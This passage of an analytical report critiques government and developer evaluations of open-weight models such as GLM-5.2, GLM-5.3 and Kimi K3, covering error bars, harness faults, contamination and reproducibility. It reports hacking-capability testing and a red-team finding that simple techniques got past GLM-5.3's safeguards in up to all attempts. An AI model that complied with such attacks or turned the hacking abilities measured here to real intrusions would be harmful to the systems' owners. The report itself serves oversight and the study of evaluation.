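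The choice of benchmarks is weaker. All the models scored above 90% on GPQA-Diamond and at least 95% on the three mathematics tests, so four of the nine benchmarks barely distinguish between them. Only one benchmark, PortBench, was private, whereas the DeepSeek V4 evaluation had two. CAISI stated in that evaluation that it had fixed the set of benchmarks in advance. It did not state this here, although it had added ExploitBench and removed a test of abstract reasoning.

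Programs graded most of the capability tests, but LLM judges graded one of the science tests and decided whether models had complied with malicious requests. CAISI does not describe any comparison of these verdicts with human ones. The test of malicious hacking requests had only 30 items, so a refusal rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

The safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2 without extra filters to the American models with their developers' extra filters on. This matches how people would use each model if they downloaded GLM-5.2 and paid for access to the others. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own service might give different results. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with those filters off. Ordinary customers cannot get these versions, so outsiders could not fully repeat the capability tests.

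### Error bars that look too narrow

CAISI reports a standard error for nearly every capability score, which most developers do not. Some of these errors look too small, however. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, and a score of 97.1% on 30 answers has a standard error of about 3.1 points, not 1.2. The smaller figure is what the usual formula gives for 210 separate answers:

√(0.971 × 0.029 / 210) = 0.012.

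CAISI seems to have run each of the 30 problems seven times and treated the answers as if they came from 210 different problems. The resulting margin of error may be reasonable for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on those 30 problems), but it is too narrow for generalised accuracy (accuracy on similar problems). NIST's own statisticians had drawn this distinction.

The same issue affects ExploitBench, which matters more for national security. Each of its 41 tasks has 16 "flags", milestones that run from crashing the program to taking control of it. CAISI's standard errors for all four models in the table match the formula for 41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 independent flags, which would mean each task was run three times. But the flags depend heavily on one another, because a model that cannot crash the program will miss nearly all the other flags. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation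 of 20 points, 41 tasks give a standard error of about 3 points instead of 1.

CAISI's report does not give the formula, so this is a reconstruction from its published figures. The wider margins would not change the main finding, since Mythos Preview leads GLM-5.2 by 36 points on ExploitBench, but they would make it much harder to rank two models that score 38% and 41%.

### Kimi K3 and the British tests

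The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release. They gave 95% confidence intervals and labelled the findings preliminary. CAISI explains that the way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to a small selection of hacking tests. Kimi K3's place in their overall ranking of hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' places.

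Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on the simulated company network, while the two best American models succeeded in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But if two models were equally good, a gap as large as one against seven would occur only about 2% of the time. The test was therefore large enough to show that the best American model was ahead, but not to measure its lead precisely.

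The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, although CAISI had reported 21.4% six days earlier. The institutes do not explain the change. They could have used a different scaffold, or counted the best of several attempts instead of the average. A discrepancy of this size matters because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 differ by only eight points in the assessment.

The UK AI Security Institute's separate work on GLM-5.2 is a partial check on CAISI's. It found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which agrees with CAISI, and about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks against simulated networks. It concluded that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The agreement is encouraging, but the two institutes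 work closely together and may share methods and mistakes.

### Joint testing by several institutes

The International Network has organised joint exercises in which institutes from several countries run the same tests. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability, and whether it made up facts missing from a text it was given. Later exercises covered ten languages and then AI agents. The institutes designed the exercises to find and fix differences in their methods, not to measure how often governments would agree on a model's score.

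Japan's test of GLM-5.3, conducted outside any joint exercise, shows more clearly why institutes disagree. Z.ai released the model on August 14, 2026. On September 17, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Japan's institute then ran all 41 ExploitBench tasks once each, with a limit of 300 exchanges per task, and published its results on October 30.

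GLM-5.3's first score was implausibly low, at 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades an attack, so it could not have scored on them, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The logs also contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4% of exchanges.

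The institute changed three settings so that the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step, kept new reasoning in the context, and explicitly turned on the reasoning mode. Every task then received a grade, and GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, nearly 14 times the original score. The table converts the scores from different evaluators to percentages.

| Model | Japan, first settings | Japan, new settings | CAISI | Z.ai |
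|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.3** | 3.8% | 52.1% | About 61%, best of three attempts | 54.4% |
| **GLM-5.2** | 17.5% | 21.0% | 21.4%, or 24% in the joint assessment | – |
| **Opus 4.8** | 32.6% | Not re-run | 38.1% | – |

With the new settings, the Japanese score for GLM-5.2 is almost identical to CAISI's first score. CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3 is unsurprising, because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and Japan made only one. The difference for Opus 4.8 is harder to explain. CAISI tested a version without the developer's extra filters, and if Japan used the public version, refusals could account for some of the difference.

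An agency that looked only at the first average would have concluded that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. The Japanese researchers noticed the fault because the score was implausible and others had already reported that the model was good at hacking. They would have had no such reports for an unreleased model. They also changed all three settings at once, so they could not tell which mattered most, and another institute could easily make the same mistake with the next model.

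The three matching scores show that ExploitBench gives reproducible results when evaluators set it up properly, but not that GLM-5.3 could break into someone's computer. All the evaluators used the same 41 publicly known flaws, so the model may have seen descriptions or working attacks during training. Japan's institute also notes that the test runs the browser's JavaScript software by itself, without the protections that surround it in a real browser.

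### A developer's own figures

Developers describe their models and publish test results in system cards or model cards. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* compares the model with rivals on many benchmarks, including three on hacking. This is an improvement on GLM-5.2. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results on hacking, agent hijacking or safeguards for that earlier model.

Z.ai chose the benchmarks, ran its own model on them, and reported each score without a margin of error. Its ExploitBench score nevertheless falls between Japan's and CAISI's. A developer's score can evidently be accurate even if the developer has a stake in it, but buyers could not tell this one from an inflated score until the two institutes had tested the model. Z.ai also released the model's weights, which most American developers withhold, so anyone could check the claim.

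The contrast with government work would probably be less sharp for the larger American developers than for Z.ai, because they publish much longer system cards, often with results from outside testers. The International Network's guide notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Few published cards contain enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the evaluations are reproducible.

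Developers also test one another's models. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, and chose both the attacks and the comparison, so someone else should repeat the tests before an agency relies on the result. At least the GLM-5.3 tests are easy to repeat, because the model's weights are open.

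### The checklist

The table compares four government evaluations and Z.ai's card on the same questions. An entry such as "not stated" describes only the published document, and the evaluators may still have done the work.

| | DeepSeek models, 2025 | GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | GLM-5.3, Japan, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai's card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ran it** | CAISI | CAISI | CAISI and the UK institute | Japan's institute | The developer |
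| **Access to the model** | Weights, on CAISI's servers | Weights, on CAISI's servers | Hosted in a way that limited the tests | Open-weight model | Complete |
| **Who graded** | Not stated in the announcement | Programs, with LLM judges for some tests | A program on ExploitBench | A program | A program on ExploitBench |
| **Items and trials** | 19 benchmarks | 9 capability benchmarks with 30 to 489 items where stated; trials mostly not stated | 41 tasks; 10 attempts on the network | 41 tasks, one attempt each | Many benchmarks; trials not stated in the score table |
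| **Margins of error** | None in the announcement | Yes, but some look too narrow | Yes, 95% intervals | None in the published averages | None in the score table |
| **Protection against contamination** | Some private benchmarks | One private capability benchmark | Some private tests | None; the flaws are public | Mostly public benchmarks |
| **What was released** | Results and a technical report | Results, settings and token budgets | Results and a short account of the method | Results and a detailed report | Scores and the weights |
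| **Outside repeat** | Possible for the public tests | Close match on ExploitBench in Japan | None by a separate team | Similar scores from CAISI and Z.ai | Similar scores from CAISI and Japan |

The government evaluations do best on independence from the developer. Governments paid for all four, and no developer could veto the findings. The evaluations also name the model versions they compare and describe the test conditions. CAISI first reproduces one of the developer's own scores, a check that would have caught a fault like the one in Japan's first run. Other institutes could adopt this check with little extra work.

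Protection against contamination is uneven because institutes rely heavily on public benchmarks, which let them compare results. Records are the weakest area. None of these evaluations came with full transcripts, and the DeepSeek V4 evaluation is the only one in which CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks beforehand. Institutes have good reasons to withhold transcripts of working attacks, but CAISI could publish the models' answers to public mathematics and science questions with little risk.

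Outsiders cannot judge several points from the public record. CAISI keeps logs, which its staff searched for cheating, but outsiders cannot tell how many runs it discarded from a particular evaluation or why. It may have checked its LLM judges against human graders without saying so. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Commerce Department officials changed the wording or timing of a report, or whether CAISI's unpublished evaluations of American models are better or worse than its published ones of Chinese models.

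Cost hardly justifies the lack of outside repeats, at least for open-weight models. Japan's institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench tasks took about 74 hours and cost $679 in usage fees, which a university department could afford. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests of American models with their filters off, because only the developers can supply those versions.
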